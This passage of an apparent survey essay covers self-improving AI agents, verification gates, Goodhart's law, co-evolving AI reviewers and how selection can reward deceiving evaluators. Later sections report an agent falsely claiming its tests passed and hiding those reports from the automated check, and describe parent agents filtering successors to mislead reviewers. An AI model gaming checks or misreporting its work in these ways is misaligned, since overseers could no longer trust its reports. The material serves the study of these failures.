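The searcher always finds an improvement if the list contains one, and it never returns a false one. Both guarantees apply to the score within the time limit, not the true score. The limits can change between rounds, provided the searcher can calculate them before it starts. Schmidhuber had already argued that Rice's theorem matters little to a machine that will encounter only a limited number of events in its lifetime.

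For agents that act in an environment, exact checking requires more assumptions. The number of steps, possible actions and possible observations must be limited, and the searcher must know the exact probability of each response from the environment. An agent playing a board game with dice can meet these conditions, but a coding agent working for customers can't.

### Three accepted updates and a worse agent

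A time-limited score can rise while the true score falls. Suppose an agent faces six tasks, the test allows one hour for each, and the true score is the number of tasks the agent eventually gets right. The first version solves all six but takes two hours on each, so it scores 0 on the test. Each update then brings one task within the time limit but makes the agent get another wrong.

| Version | Right within an hour | Right after two hours | Wrong | Measured score | True score |
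|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| After update 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| After update 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| After update 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

A gate that is sound and complete for the measured score accepts all three updates. By the end, the measured score is accurate, but the agent gets only half as many tasks right as it did at the start. Moser and colleagues prove that the same can happen with any even number of tasks. No program in the example is written to fool the gate or even refers to it. The example is a simple case of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become less reliable once people or machines select on it.

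Whether the last version is really worse depends on what the agent is for. If the customers need every answer within the hour, the measured score is the true score, and all three updates are improvements. The example assumes the customers would rather wait two hours than get a wrong answer.

Moser and colleagues suggest keeping the short limit for everyday selection and occasionally re-testing with a longer one. With a limit of three hours, the four versions would score 6, 5, 4 and 3, so a re-test after the first update would show the loss. A firm that waited until after the third update would need a saved copy of the original to undo the damage. Re-testing works only if the longer limit is long enough. An agent that takes four hours over a task would still score 0 on it with a three-hour limit. Nobody knows how fast the true score could fall if the proposer learned the re-test schedule and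 adapted to it.

For a firm with a benchmark, this example is probably a stronger warning than the impossibility theorem. The theorem rules out a perfect gate for all programs, which the firm didn't have, but the loss in the example can happen with the kind of time-limited test that firms already use.

### Gates for narrower jobs

The impossibility results are worst-case. They show that every general gate fails in at least one case, but not that it fails often. They also don't rule out self-improvement or useful gates for restricted settings.

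One option is to give up completeness. A test that accepts a change only with a valid proof, as in the Gödel machine, can be sound, but Moser and colleagues show that it must miss infinitely many real improvements. This is because a program can list everything a proof system proves, but no program can list all the real improvements, since it would have to recognise every current program that scores 0 by running forever.

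Amin (2026) argues in *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* that gates of this kind are becoming practical because language models can now write both the changes and the proofs. A small program checks each proof, so nobody has to trust the model. In one example, the system is an interpreter, a program that runs other programs, and it can modify its own rules. The gate accepts a change only if it comes with a proof that everything that worked before still gives the same result. It accepts a proposal to treat a number at the start of an expression as multiplication, so that (2 3 4) now gives 24 while (+ 1 2) still gives 3. It refuses a proposal to double every numerical result, which would turn that 3 into a 6. The proof guarantees that the change doesn't damage existing behaviour, but it doesn't show that anyone wanted the new feature.

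Another option is to restrict the changes. In an experiment by Lu, an agent repairs tiny programs by choosing the logical operators in a fixed structure. Each program has eight yes-or-no inputs, so the checker can try all 256 cases and never makes a mistake. When the agent could edit every operator, it could produce 2,187 different functions. Blind search needed 1,094 checks on average to find the right one, while a search that used the checker's counterexamples needed about 10. When the agent could edit only the lowest layer of operators, it could produce 81 functions, and no better search could reach the others. Narrow permissions make a gate easier to build, but they exclude some better designs.

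A few tests can even guarantee correct answers on infinitely many inputs if people know enough about the task. Lu (2026), in *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents*, gives the example of a hidden rule that adds up some of the last three binary digits of a number and answers 1 if the sum is odd. The answers for 1, 2 and 4 are enough to identify the rule, because each number has a single 1 in a different position. Three other tests, on 3, 5 and 6, are not enough, because a rule that adds the last two digits and a rule that uses only the third from the end agree on all three but disagree on 1. Lu proves that no general procedure can work out from arbitrary programs which tests would be enough, though people can supply that information when they have it.

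A gate can also include a person's judgment, in which case the theorems don't apply, because they cover only fully automatic procedures. But engineers make mistakes too, and an agent can learn to predict their judgments much as it can learn to predict a test's results.

All these guarantees depend on the gate staying the same while it judges a change. In Amin's system the gate's rules can change, but only if another gate one level up approves. Pu and colleagues warn that an update to the improver may relax the standards for accepting later updates, so any guarantee for the old version needs checking again.

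## What happens when machines also set the test?

A test that never changes is easy to reason about, but it limits how far selection can go. Suppose the firm's coding agents improve until several pass all 200 tasks. The firm can no longer use its rule to choose between them, and an agent that could handle much harder work gets no more descendants than one that barely passes all 200. Alex Iacob, a PhD student who works on the problem, says in the University of Cambridge's *The Red Queen hypothesis* that the test becomes "a ceiling the agent cannot climb past".

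*The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) describes a search for better paper-writing agents in which the same AI reviewer scored every paper from start to finish. By the end, the reviewer accepted all 75 papers in the set that guided the search, so its decisions could no longer separate good writing agents from better ones. People had accepted the human-written papers in the same dataset at a far lower rate.

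The firm could write harder tests, but that takes people's time. For some work, such as writing a research paper, no automatic test exists. So researchers have started letting machines design the evaluator too.

When machines also set the test, an agent's fitness can change between rounds even if the agent doesn't, so theorems that assume a fixed environment don't apply. Scores from different rounds also stop being comparable. Suppose an AI reviewer passes 30 of agent X's 40 patches, and a stricter reviewer then replaces it and passes 22 of agent Y's 40. If the stricter reviewer would have passed only 18 of X's patches, Y is the better agent by the current standard, despite its lower score.

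### Beating the parent and getting nowhere

The firm might have each new agent compete against its parent and keep the winner, instead of using a fixed test. But three agents can beat one another in a circle, as the rivals in the market example did. Each figure in the table below is the row agent's win percentage minus 50. For instance, A wins 90% of its contests with B, and C wins 60% of its contests with A.

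| | Against A | Against B | Against C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | +40 | −10 |
| B | −40 | 0 | +40 |
| C | +10 | −40 | 0 |

If the firm starts with A, it will switch to C, then to B, then back to A, even though each successor beat its parent.

Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019), in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, proved that we can always split such a contest into a ranked part and a cyclic part. Their theorem covers games in which one side's gain is the other's loss and both sides choose from the same set of agents. If φ(v, w) is agent v's result against agent w, then

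φ(v, w) = f(v) − f(w) + c(v, w)

where f is a rating and c is the cyclic part, which averages zero for every agent over the whole population. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026), which applies the idea to people's preferences between language-model answers, sets out the calculation. An agent's rating is its average result against the population, and the cyclic part is whatever the ratings don't explain. For a given population, only one such split exists.

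In the table, A's rating is (0 + 40 − 10)/3 = 10, B's is 0 and C's is −10. On ratings alone, A would beat C by 20 points. But the cyclic part adds 30 points for A against B, for B against C, and for C against A, so C beats A by 10 despite having the lowest rating. If the cyclic part added only 15 points, A would beat both B and C, and a firm that started with A would keep it.

When a game has no cyclic part, an agent that beats its parent also beats every earlier ancestor. Training an agent against recent versions of itself therefore works well in games such as chess and Go. Balduzzi and colleagues note that few games are purely ranked or purely cyclic, so a developer can't assume that an agent that beats its parent also beats earlier ancestors.

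The ratings also depend on which agents are in the population. If the firm makes ten copies of C, B's average rises to 30, C's becomes −2.5 and A's falls to −5. A drops from first to last although no agent has changed. Balduzzi and colleagues avoid this problem by measuring new agents against a mixture of old ones that no member of the population can beat on average. Here the mixture is four parts A, one part B and four parts C, and making more copies of C doesn't change C's total share. In two games about dividing limited resources, training against mixtures of this kind produced much stronger populations than training against the latest agent alone.

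Their theorem doesn't directly cover a writer and a reviewer, because the two do different jobs, but such a pair can also go in circles. Suppose a reviewer marks down long papers, so the writers that survive write short ones. The next reviewer marks papers down for missing detail, so long papers come back, and a third reviewer marks them down for length again.

In 1973 the evolutionary biologist Leigh Van Valen proposed that species have to keep adapting just to survive, because the species around them are adapting too. He called this the Red Queen hypothesis, after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who tells Alice that she must run as fast as she can just to stay where she is. If cheetahs and gazelles both get faster, the cheetahs may catch no more gazelles than before. Today's gazelles would still outrun the cheetahs of the past, whereas an agent caught in a cycle might lose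 to opponents that its ancestors beat. Contests between current rivals look the same in both cases, so a developer has to bring back old opponents or use a fixed standard to tell them apart.

### The Red Queen Gödel Machine

The system that Iacob and colleagues published in June 2026, and later revised, lets evaluators evolve but holds them to a standard of that sort. It works like this:

1. Each entry in its archive is a workspace. The workspace contains agents that do the task, such as a coder, an evaluator, such as a code reviewer, and a meta-agent that can rewrite all of them and itself. The program that runs the search and records the scores stays outside, where no agent can edit it.
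2. The search proceeds in epochs. During an epoch, one frozen reviewer judges the work of every coder. The search picks parents by clade metaproductivity, as the Huxley-Gödel Machine does.
3. Meanwhile the search also produces new reviewers, which become challengers. The system tests them on a ground-truth anchor, a fixed set of cases with trusted answers. For paper reviewers, the anchor is 100 papers that people accepted or rejected. For proof graders it is 100 proofs that people marked, and for code reviewers it is a set of accepted and rejected code changes.
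4. At a checkpoint, the reviewer with the best result on the anchor takes over. In a tie, the current reviewer stays.
5. If the reviewer changes, the system erases every score that depended on the old one. It keeps the agents, their past work and any scores that came from running the code. When the search returns to an old agent, the new reviewer judges the saved work.

The "best result" in step 4 is a cautious estimate that the reviewer's true accuracy should exceed with 95% probability. A challenger that gets 9 of 10 cases right has an estimate of about 0.64, while one that gets 85 of 100 right has about 0.78. The second would win, because 9 out of 10 could easily be luck.

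Erasure matters because clade metaproductivity pools the results of a whole lineage, so a lenient reviewer's marks would otherwise keep inflating the figures of every lineage it had judged. When Iacob and colleagues switched erasure off, the ranking of agents hardly moved after a change of reviewer, and the reviewer changes eventually stopped. Re-scoring everything too often would take a lot of computation, so the checkpoints come after 1, 2, 4, 8 evaluations and so on. With a budget of 12,288 evaluations, the system has to redo fewer than 25,000 scores in total, compared with about 75 million if it redid all of them after every evaluation.

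The anchor also limits how much worse a new reviewer can be. Let Q be a reviewer's true score on the anchor, and suppose every estimate of it is within δ of the truth. Then

Q(new) ≥ Q(old) − 2δ

The new reviewer won, so its estimate was at least as high as the old one's. Its true score can be at most δ below its estimate, and the old reviewer's at most δ above, so the new reviewer's true score could be lower by up to 2δ. With δ = 0.03, a reviewer whose true score is 0.80 could lose its place to one whose true score is just over 0.74. If the system makes fresh estimates at every checkpoint, these drops in true score could add up.

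Testing every candidate on the whole anchor makes δ zero. Each new reviewer then gets at least one more case right than the one it replaces, so a 100-case anchor allows at most 100 replacements, and a replaced reviewer can never return. The anchor prevents cycles because each reviewer's rating doesn't depend on which other reviewers are in the population.

Writers and provers have no such rating. Iacob and colleagues can identify the best writer under each epoch's reviewer, but they have no fixed scale for comparing winners from different epochs. The guarantees also assume that freezing a reviewer keeps it the same. If the company that runs the underlying model updates it mid-epoch, the reviewer's judgements may shift even though its instructions haven't changed.

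### Results on code

Iacob and colleagues compared their system with a Huxley-style search in which the evaluators never change. On DeepSWE, a benchmark of long software-engineering tasks, the best coder from the co-evolving search passed 23 of 28 held-out tasks (82.1%), and the best from the fixed search passed 21 (75.0%). A coder passes a task when its code passes the official tests, so no AI judge affects these figures. But the sample is small, and the difference is only two tasks. With more reasoning effort, the co-evolved coder passed 24 tasks, and the fixed-search coder passed 22 or 23 depending on the setting.

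The co-evolving search needed more computing to find its best coder, about 590 million tokens against the fixed search's 430 million. But the fixed search continued to about 2.5 billion tokens without finding a better coder than its earlier best, so extra computing didn't help it catch up.

It is less clear whether the evolving reviewer caused the improvement. The system changed its code reviewer 11 times, and the winning coder appeared after only three of those changes. All the reviewers before the last accepted more than 80% of the patches that failed the tests, so their verdicts can't have guided the search much. The last one accepted 21% of failing patches, but only 35% of those that passed. The search may have benefited in another way, since 83% of the code changes it kept affected parts that the coder and the reviewer shared, and a tool that helps a reviewer read a program may help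 a coder too. Alternatively, the two extra tasks may have been luck.

On Polyglot, co-evolution led by 119 tasks to 116 out of 166, at a lower search cost. Both benchmarks favor co-evolution, but neither gives strong evidence that it finds better coders.

People can also write a test that changes during the search. In a separate experiment, agents wrote reward functions for a simulated four-legged robot that was learning to walk. People wrote a schedule that put wider obstacles in the robot's path as the search went on. Iacob and colleagues checked whether the agents' reward functions could also teach the robot to jump. All five searches with the schedule produced a jumping robot, compared with three of the five in which the walking task stayed the same.

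### Results that rest on machine judges

Only other AI systems judged the research papers. Iacob and colleagues had each writing agent produce 100 papers and gave them to a panel of four AI reviewers. The table compares the acceptance rates with the same panel's acceptance rate for human-written papers, half of which had been accepted by people.

| AI reviewer | Papers by the fixed-search writer | Papers by the best co-evolved writer | Human-written papers |
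|---|---|---|---|
| Sakana's prompt, written by people | 1% | 5% | 13% |
| Reviewer from the earlier hyperagents | 12% | 40% | 25% |
| Reviewer from the fixed search | 64% | 86% | 45% |
| Adversarial reviewer from the co-evolving search | 10% | 31% | 32% |
| Average | 21.8% | 40.5% | 28.8% |

The best co-evolved writer took about five times as much searching as its rival, but another from the same run reached 38.8% with nearly the same amount of searching as the rival. The adversarial reviewer came from the same search as the winning writers, so it might favour them. Without that reviewer, the averages are about 26% and 44%, and the gap is just as large. The co-evolved writers therefore do better with a range of AI reviewers. No human reviewed the papers, so it is unknown whether they contain better research.

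The proof-writing experiment gives a reason for caution. The best co-evolved prover scored an average of 4.33 out of 7 from three AI graders, ahead of a human-designed system at 4.07. However, one of the graders had evolved alongside that prover. The other two gave the co-evolved prover an average of 4.03 and the human-designed system 4.08, so the lead disappears without the co-evolved grader. These averages imply that the co-evolved grader gave its own prover about 4.9 and the rival about 4.05. It may have detected merits that the other graders missed, since its scores agreed best with human marks on a separate set of proofs. But an agent and an evaluator that evolve together could also develop the same errors in judging proofs, and scores from AI graders alone can't show which happened here.

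The evidence about the evaluators is firmer, because people supplied the marks to compare against. The full system's grader matched the human mark exactly on 67% of 548 proofs, compared with 56% for a version whose evaluator never changed. The proofs came from only 20 problems, so the margins of error overlap.

### Leniency towards machine-written papers

The reviewer from the fixed search accepted 45% of the human-written papers but 64% to 86% of the machine-written ones. It had agreed with people on 88% of the human-written papers, more than any other reviewer in the study, so its anchor score didn't reveal the problem. Sakana's prompt was harder on the machine-written papers, so not every reviewer was more lenient toward them.

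A closely related bias is self-preference, in which a model rates its own writing too highly. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng found in 2024 that a model's self-preference correlates with its ability to recognise its own text. Iacob and colleagues also cite later work in which self-preference persisted when the judge's own answer was worse. Their own data can't separate self-preference from quality, because a fair reviewer would also have accepted more of the machine-written papers if they were better than the human ones.

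They tried to correct the leniency anyway. After each change of reviewer, the system collects the machine-written papers that the old reviewer had accepted into an adversarial pool, and challengers earn credit for rejecting them. A challenger's score is

½ × (share of the anchor's good papers it accepts) + ¼ × (share of the anchor's bad papers it rejects) + ¼ × (share of the pool it rejects)

The reviewer that won under this rule accepted 32% of human-written papers and 29% to 31% of papers by the co-evolved writers. The search wrote this reviewer's instructions, which include the line "Do not be swayed by fluent writing alone."

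Making the reviewer stricter with machine-written papers also led it to reject more good papers written by people. The new reviewer agreed with people on 80% of the held-out human-written papers, down from 84% for the one it replaced. The test had 50 good and 50 bad papers, so these rates imply that the new reviewer wrongly rejected 19 good papers, up from 12, and wrongly accepted one bad paper, down from four.

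The rule also assumes that every paper in the pool deserves rejection, which nobody checked. A reviewer that learned to reject any text it recognized as machine-written would do very well on the pool. Iacob and colleagues describe the result as equally stringent on machine and human work, but equal acceptance rates are fair only if the two sets of papers are equally good. The rule does target a weakness that the anchor misses, but it replaces one untested assumption with another.

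### Weaker anchors

*DUET* (Gao, Pal and colleagues, 2026) uses human answers much more sparingly. The system, released in October, has a solver that does tasks and a grader that scores and criticises the results. A third agent reads the record of each round and revises the grader's instructions in odd-numbered rounds and the solver's in even-numbered ones. This agent may search the web for good practice but never sees a correct answer. A separate set of tasks with known answers is used only to decide which version to keep and when to stop.

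On a benchmark of financial questions, the solver's score rose from 92.8% to 96.5%. Two established methods that kept the grader fixed reached about 94%, and stayed below 96% even when they could use the benchmark's own evaluator during training. The grader also improved. Its choice of the better of two answers to the same question matched the benchmark's in 75% of cases, up from 68%. Agreement rose by ten points on office tasks with spreadsheets, but by less than one point on two other benchmarks.

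When Gao and colleagues improved the grader but kept the solver fixed, agreement rose by only about one point. A changing solver seems to help by producing new kinds of mistakes for the grader to learn from. But a solver can improve while its grader still judges poorly. When both agents started with deliberately bad instructions, the solver recovered almost completely, while the grader's agreement rose only from 68.0% to 68.8%. All these figures come from the benchmarks' own evaluators, and no humans judged the results.

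*Verify by Doing* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses no known answers. In its November system, an Actor attempts a single task several times and an Evaluator inspects what it did. For a budget, for example, the Evaluator opens the workbook and recalculates the totals instead of only checking for the right headings. The Actor and Evaluator can both change their procedures between attempts, but the request, the rules for accepting changes and the instructions of a separate AI reviewer stay fixed. The reviewer compares the old and new Evaluators' reports on the same work twice, swapping their order the second time, and the new Evaluator replaces the old one only if the reviewer prefers its report both times.

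On 600 office-automation tasks, the success rate was 22.3% for a single attempt, 31.2% for the best of six attempts as chosen by the original Evaluator, and 37.0% for the full system. Freezing the Evaluator lowered the full system's rate by 1.6 points to 35.4%, while preventing new inspections but still allowing changes to the Evaluator lowered it by 2.7 points to 34.3%. Looking at the work again therefore seems to have mattered somewhat more than revising the standards for judging it. But each version's score had a standard deviation of nearly two points across three runs, so the order could be due to chance.

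Lin and colleagues also ran the Red Queen Gödel Machine on these tasks, without its labelled anchor and limited to one task at a time, and it scored 33.7%. This is weak evidence about the original system, which relies on its anchor. A more useful comparison is with a search that could use the benchmark's real scores, which reached 42.6%. Careful inspection recovered much, but not all, of the benefit of having those scores.

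More inspection may not fix the remaining errors. In one case the Evaluator mistook the date a file was saved for the date of a business transaction and chose a wrong result. If the Actor, the Evaluator and the reviewer all run on the same model, they may all make that mistake. Lin and colleagues tested only three rounds of changes, so nobody knows whether such errors would build up across thirty rounds.

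### How well models judge research

A system that designs its successors has to decide which ideas are worth trying, but a research proposal, unlike a budget, has no totals that a machine can recalculate. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested how well models make such choices in AI safety research. In August they released 92 pairs of proposals, all written by a model, along with experienced researchers' views on which proposal in each pair was better.

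Getting reliable answers from people was hard. When researchers rated the proposals on their own, they agreed only about 53% of the time, hardly more than chance. After they discussed their disagreements in pairs, agreement rose to 68% among the ratings they felt strongly confident about. Baig and colleagues then kept only pairs of proposals whose ratings differed by at least two points on a five-point scale, which raised agreement to an estimated 77%.

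The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose the researchers' favourite 60% of the time. With 92 pairs, the margin of error is about ten points either way, so this is barely distinguishable from guessing. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the best models on general tests of agents, so skill at other work doesn't seem to guarantee this kind of judgement.

One commenter on the *TASTE* post objected that neither the researchers nor the models had a fair chance. By the commenter's estimate, the researchers spent around ten minutes on each proposal, and the best model used few tokens and couldn't search the web. More effort might raise the models' scores or change the researchers' minds about which proposals were better. Baig and colleagues found that the best model did better, at 69%, when the two proposals answered different questions, and they expect future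 models to close the gap. For now, an AI judge of research ideas needs to be anchored to human judgment more than a proof grader does, and that anchor is much harder to build.

### Where the criterion comes from

Machines write much of the standard in these systems. The paper reviewers in the Red Queen Gödel Machine began with a request to read a paper carefully and accept or reject it, and the search turned this into detailed rules about novelty, evidence and overclaiming. But people's decisions on 100 papers had the most influence on which set of rules survived. People also decided that the adversarial pool should count for a quarter of a challenger's score. In DUET, people wrote the tasks and the directions for revising the grader, and in Lin and colleagues' system they wrote the request that the Evaluator checks. Where this human guidance doesn't cover a case, a model judge relies on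 ideas of good work that it learned in training.

An anchor therefore changes the limit on improvement but doesn't remove it. A reviewer that matches all 100 decisions can't improve any further by that measure, and it will match people's mistakes as well as their good judgements. If those people tended to reject sound but unexciting papers, the reviewer with the best score would too. Iacob and colleagues acknowledge this and conclude that gains beyond the anchor must come from extra objectives, like the adversarial pool, which someone also has to choose. If the machines chose them, or picked a new anchor at each checkpoint, the bound would only compare reviewers by the machines' latest standard, and the reviewers could move steadily further from people's decisions over a long series of successful replacements.

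## What else does selection reward when the test is imperfect?

A hundred marked papers, like a suite of 200 programming tasks, measure only part of what people want. Selection based on scores favours whatever raises them, which includes real improvement but also luck, habits that help only on the test, and skill at misleading the evaluator.

The economist Charles Goodhart, then an adviser at the Bank of England, described this problem in 1975, when he wrote that a statistical regularity tends to collapse "once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". In the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's better-known wording, a measure that becomes a target ceases to be a good measure. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) sorts the failures that Goodhart's law covers into four types.

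| Variant | What goes wrong | Example from successor design |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | The proxy is the true score plus noise, so the highest scores contain a lot of lucky noise | The top agent on the test is partly the one that happened to get tasks it finds easy |
| Extremal | Selection pushes the proxy to extreme values, where its old link with the true score breaks down | Short patches usually mean careful work, but the very shortest leave out the error handling |
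| Causal | People raise the proxy in a way that doesn't affect the true score | Careful agents write more tests, so the firm adds twenty standard tests to every agent's work, and the careless agents stay careless |
| Adversarial | An agent with goals of its own exploits the fact that people select by the proxy | A parent agent learns what the reviewer checks, and proposes only successors that pass and share its preferences |

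Every inexact measure has the regressional problem. Suppose 100 agents differ in ability with a standard deviation of six tasks, and luck independently shifts their scores with the same standard deviation. The top score will typically be about 21 tasks above the average, but only about half of that lead reflects ability. The top scorer is still the firm's best bet, though the firm will be too optimistic about it. The other three variants can lead the firm to choose an agent worse than one picked at random.

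The adversarial variant can also be hard to spot. Suppose a parent agent prefers successors that make small edits, and it can tell which candidates the test will overrate. It drafts 400 equally able candidates, half with small edits and half with large ones. The test overrates half of each group and underrates the other half. The agent submits only the overrated small-edit candidates and the underrated large-edit ones. Half of the 200 submissions make small edits, just as in the drafts, so checking edit size would reveal nothing odd. But when the firm keeps the top-scoring half, every candidate it keeps makes small edits. In the general case Manheim and Garrabrant describe, the firm's measure is the firm's goal plus an error X, and the agent filters by the agent's goal multiplied by X, which helps the agent only once the firm selects.

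### Does usefulness follow fitness?

If every program has some chance of producing a locked copy of itself, and fitness has an upper limit, average fitness converges to the best reachable value, f*. Harris then considers utility, meaning how much people gain from a program. Programs with the same fitness can differ in utility, so he uses μ(f), the expected utility of a program with fitness f. He assumes that the population's utility is the sum of what each program contributes.

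If μ has no jumps between zero and f*, the population's expected utility converges to μ(f*). Nearly all programs end up with fitness close to f*, so their expected utility is close to μ(f*). The few that remain elsewhere lower the average very little, because a function without jumps has a lowest value on that range. If that value is −100 and one program in a million is that bad, the average falls by about 0.0001.

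The theorem guarantees the utility of the fittest programs, which may not be the highest utility possible. Suppose μ rises to 10 at a fitness of 2, then falls to 4 at a fitness of 3 because programs raise their fitness above 2 mostly by gaming the test. If f* is 3, the population's utility peaks and then settles at 4.

Even that promise fails if one bad program can do unlimited harm. In Harris's example, a program's utility is the logarithm of its fitness, which is minus infinity when fitness is zero. A single zero-fitness program therefore makes the average minus infinity, however small its share of the population. Real harms are presumably finite, so in principle the average recovers once bad programs are rare enough. But if each bad program does a billion units of harm, one in a million still lowers the average by 1,000. An average over the population also treats a catastrophe as a loss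 that good programs can make up for later, but they can't do so if nobody survives to run them.

### Capability plus deception

Utility and fitness come apart most worryingly when a program gains by seeming better than it is. Harris models this by giving each program two traits, c and d, where c is the underlying system and d is its strategy for misleading evaluators. Its fitness is the sum of what each contributes:

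f(c, d) = f_C(c) + f_D(d)

Successors inherit capability (c) and deception (d) independently. If 30% of a program's successors have a better c and 10% have a better d, 3% have both. Harris proves that with locking and bounded fitness, the average contributions from capability and deception both converge to their highest reachable values.

The proof assumes that the traits vary separately, so some program can eventually combine the best reachable capability with the best reachable deception, or come as close as we like. The best total is therefore the sum of the two maximums. The earlier theorem shows that average fitness converges to that total. Neither part can exceed its own maximum, so both must approach their maximums for the total to converge.

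In the smallest example, a design is either less or more capable, and it either misleads the evaluator or does not. A less capable design gets 1 unit of fitness from its work, and a more capable one gets 2. Misleading the evaluator adds 1 unit.

| Fitness | Doesn't mislead | Misleads |
|---|---|---|
| Less capable | 1 | 2 |
| More capable | 2 | 3 |

Suppose each of the four designs starts with 25% of the population and copies itself exactly. After five generations, the capable design that misleads has 79%, and after ten it has 97%. By then the capable honest design has dropped to 1.7%, level with the less capable design that misleads, because the evaluator can't tell those two apart.

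Suppose people gain 1 or 2 units from a design's real work and lose 1 whenever it misleads them. Average fitness rises from 2 to 2.97 over the ten generations, but average utility stays at exactly 1 because the loss from more deception cancels the gain from better work.

A smaller reward for misleading only slows this down. If misleading adds 0.2 instead of 1, the capable honest design still makes up 28% of the population after ten generations, but less than 1% after fifty.

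The proof applies to any second trait that adds to the score and passes on separately, such as a polite tone or tidy log files, and not just to deception. It also doesn't require any intention to deceive, only that evaluators rate the design too highly. The proof can't show how large the deception term is in practice, or whether programs can reach high values of it.

### When the assumptions fail

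Harris assumes that the two contributions add up, that a program can have any amount of either, and that successors inherit them separately.

Whether misleading adds to a design's fitness or multiplies it matters less than whether the score has a ceiling. If misleading multiplied fitness by 1.5, the capable design that misleads would still be the fittest. But if no design can have a fitness above 2, three of the four designs tie, and each approaches a third of the population. The capable design that misleads then no longer displaces the capable honest one, but it doesn't displace the less capable design that misleads either.

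Deception may also use up time or computing that would otherwise go into the work. If it lowers a capable design's real performance by 0.4 units, that design's fitness is 2 − 0.4 + 1 = 2.6. It still beats the honest design's 2, but capability no longer reaches its maximum, because the winner does only 1.6 units of real work. In this example, the honest design wins only if the loss exceeds the 1 unit gained by deception, as when a loss of 1.4 units leaves the deceptive design with a fitness of 1.6.

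Capability and the ability to mislead could also rise together. Predicting what a reviewer will look for takes some of the same skills as good engineering, so selection for capability alone may produce designs that would be better at misleading reviewers if they tried. Selection in the market that charged for tokens produced bad arithmetic through a similar link between traits.

Suppose that misleading doesn't itself reduce an agent's fitness, but the firm sometimes catches it. If the firm deletes a fraction p of the misleading agents in each round before they reproduce, the capable misleading design has a fitness of 3(1 − p). The firm must catch more than a third of them for the honest design to win. A much lower rate is enough if the firm deletes the whole lineage whenever it catches one member. With a 10% chance of discovery in each round, a misleading lineage has a 65% chance of being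 deleted within ten rounds, even though it grows faster than its honest rival until it is caught.

Penalties also change which kind of deception survives. Suppose the firm catches and deletes 40% of the agents with one misleading design and 10% of those with another. Their fitnesses are then 1.8 and 2.7, compared with 2 for the honest design. The penalty eliminates the misleading design that is easier to detect, but the other one takes over the population.

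Separate inheritance is perhaps the least realistic assumption, because an agent that fools its evaluator can't easily tell which of its edits made it better and which only made it look better. Its lineage may therefore improve more slowly. Suppose a misleading lineage starts with a fitness of 3 and gains 2% per generation, while an honest one starts at 2 and gains 5%. If they start with equal populations, the honest lineage becomes fitter in the fourteenth generation and larger in the twenty-ninth. But in the fourteenth, it makes up less than 5% of the total population. A firm with room for ten agents would probably have lost it by then, so a long-run advantage for honesty helps only if something keeps honest lineages going in the meantime.

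### Score-gaming that researchers have seen

Selection has produced something like deception in programs too simple to intend it. In *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), Joel Lehman, Jeff Clune and colleagues collected stories from researchers who evolve software and simulated creatures. One of them, Charles Ofria, wanted to stop small self-copying programs from evolving to copy themselves faster. He measured each mutant's speed in a separate test environment and removed the faster ones. The programs evolved to stop copying themselves in the test environment, so he couldn't see how fast they were elsewhere. When Ofria made the two environments look alike, the programs evolved to use their faster method only some of the time, and enough of them passed the test to spread.

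In a side experiment with the Darwin Gödel Machine, an agent gamed the score. The language model behind the agents sometimes wrote that it had used a tool and that all the tests had passed, when it had run nothing. Zhang, Hu and colleagues ran a 150-round search for agents that did this less, and scored each one from 0 to 2 on three programming tasks. One agent reached a perfect 2.0 after only two modifications, but it did so by making the false reports invisible to the automatic check, which its instructions forbade. Another agent made real improvements and scored 1.67, so a rule that kept only the top scorer would have discarded it and kept the agent that gamed the check.

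Zhang, Hu and colleagues had hidden the checking code from the agents during that search, and they found that agents gamed the check more often when they could see the code. They caught this case because the archive records every change to every agent, so they could read the change responsible. They warn that if a benchmark leaves out safety, self-improvement "could amplify misalignment over successive generations".

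The main experiment's results are more favourable. The best agent evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, a benchmark not used in its evolution, compared with 14.2% for the starting agent. When both agents ran on a newer underlying model, the evolved agent scored 59.5% on SWE-bench and the starting agent scored 19.0%. Tricks that worked only on the original test would be unlikely to carry over like this, so most of the gain was probably real.

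A design can look better than it is without anything gaming the score on purpose, or even appearing to. Several research groups use a similar loop to evolve the software that runs data centres, such as the programs that schedule jobs. An AI agent rewrites a human-written program, and a fixed set of workloads serves as the test. In *AIChilles*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) took 30 of the highest-scoring programs and searched for valid workloads on which they did worse than the human-written originals. The 30 came from three evolution systems, two language models and five applications.

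| Weakness compared with the original program | Number found |
|---|---|
| Much slower | 25 |
| Much more memory | 11 |
| Crashes or gives an invalid result | 7 |
| Gives a worse solution | 6 |

One of the original programs, 45 lines long, decides which graphics chips should run which AI models by placing each model on the least loaded chip. One evolved version has 66 lines and scores higher on the benchmark, but it is an example of extremal Goodhart that arose without anyone trying to mislead. For each chip it considers, it also checks all the others, so the number of steps grows with the square of the number of chips. To place 100 models on 10 chips, the original needs about 1,000 steps and the evolved version about 10,000. On 100 chips, the original needs about 10,000 and the evolved version about a million. The evolved version also gives larger models priority, which suited the benchmark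 but can produce worse placements when many small models are busy.

Zhou and colleagues went looking for the worst cases, so the 49 weaknesses don't show how often users would run into trouble. A slower program may also be acceptable if it produces better placements. But ordinary testing would have missed some of the faults. Four other methods, including random testing and a single AI agent told to look for weaknesses, had the same six hours but found none of the six cases of worse solutions.

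Zhou and colleagues then instructed the AI agent to avoid such weaknesses, but this didn't prevent them. When they instead penalised any candidate in which their tool found a weakness, the final programs avoided the hidden weaknesses. But the gains on the benchmark shrank, and in some cases the best robust program was close to the human-written original. Some of the apparent improvement had therefore depended on the weaknesses. Two of the teams whose systems produced the programs acknowledged that stronger evolution may more aggressively exploit an evaluator that rewards only the benchmark score.

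### How a gamed trait persists

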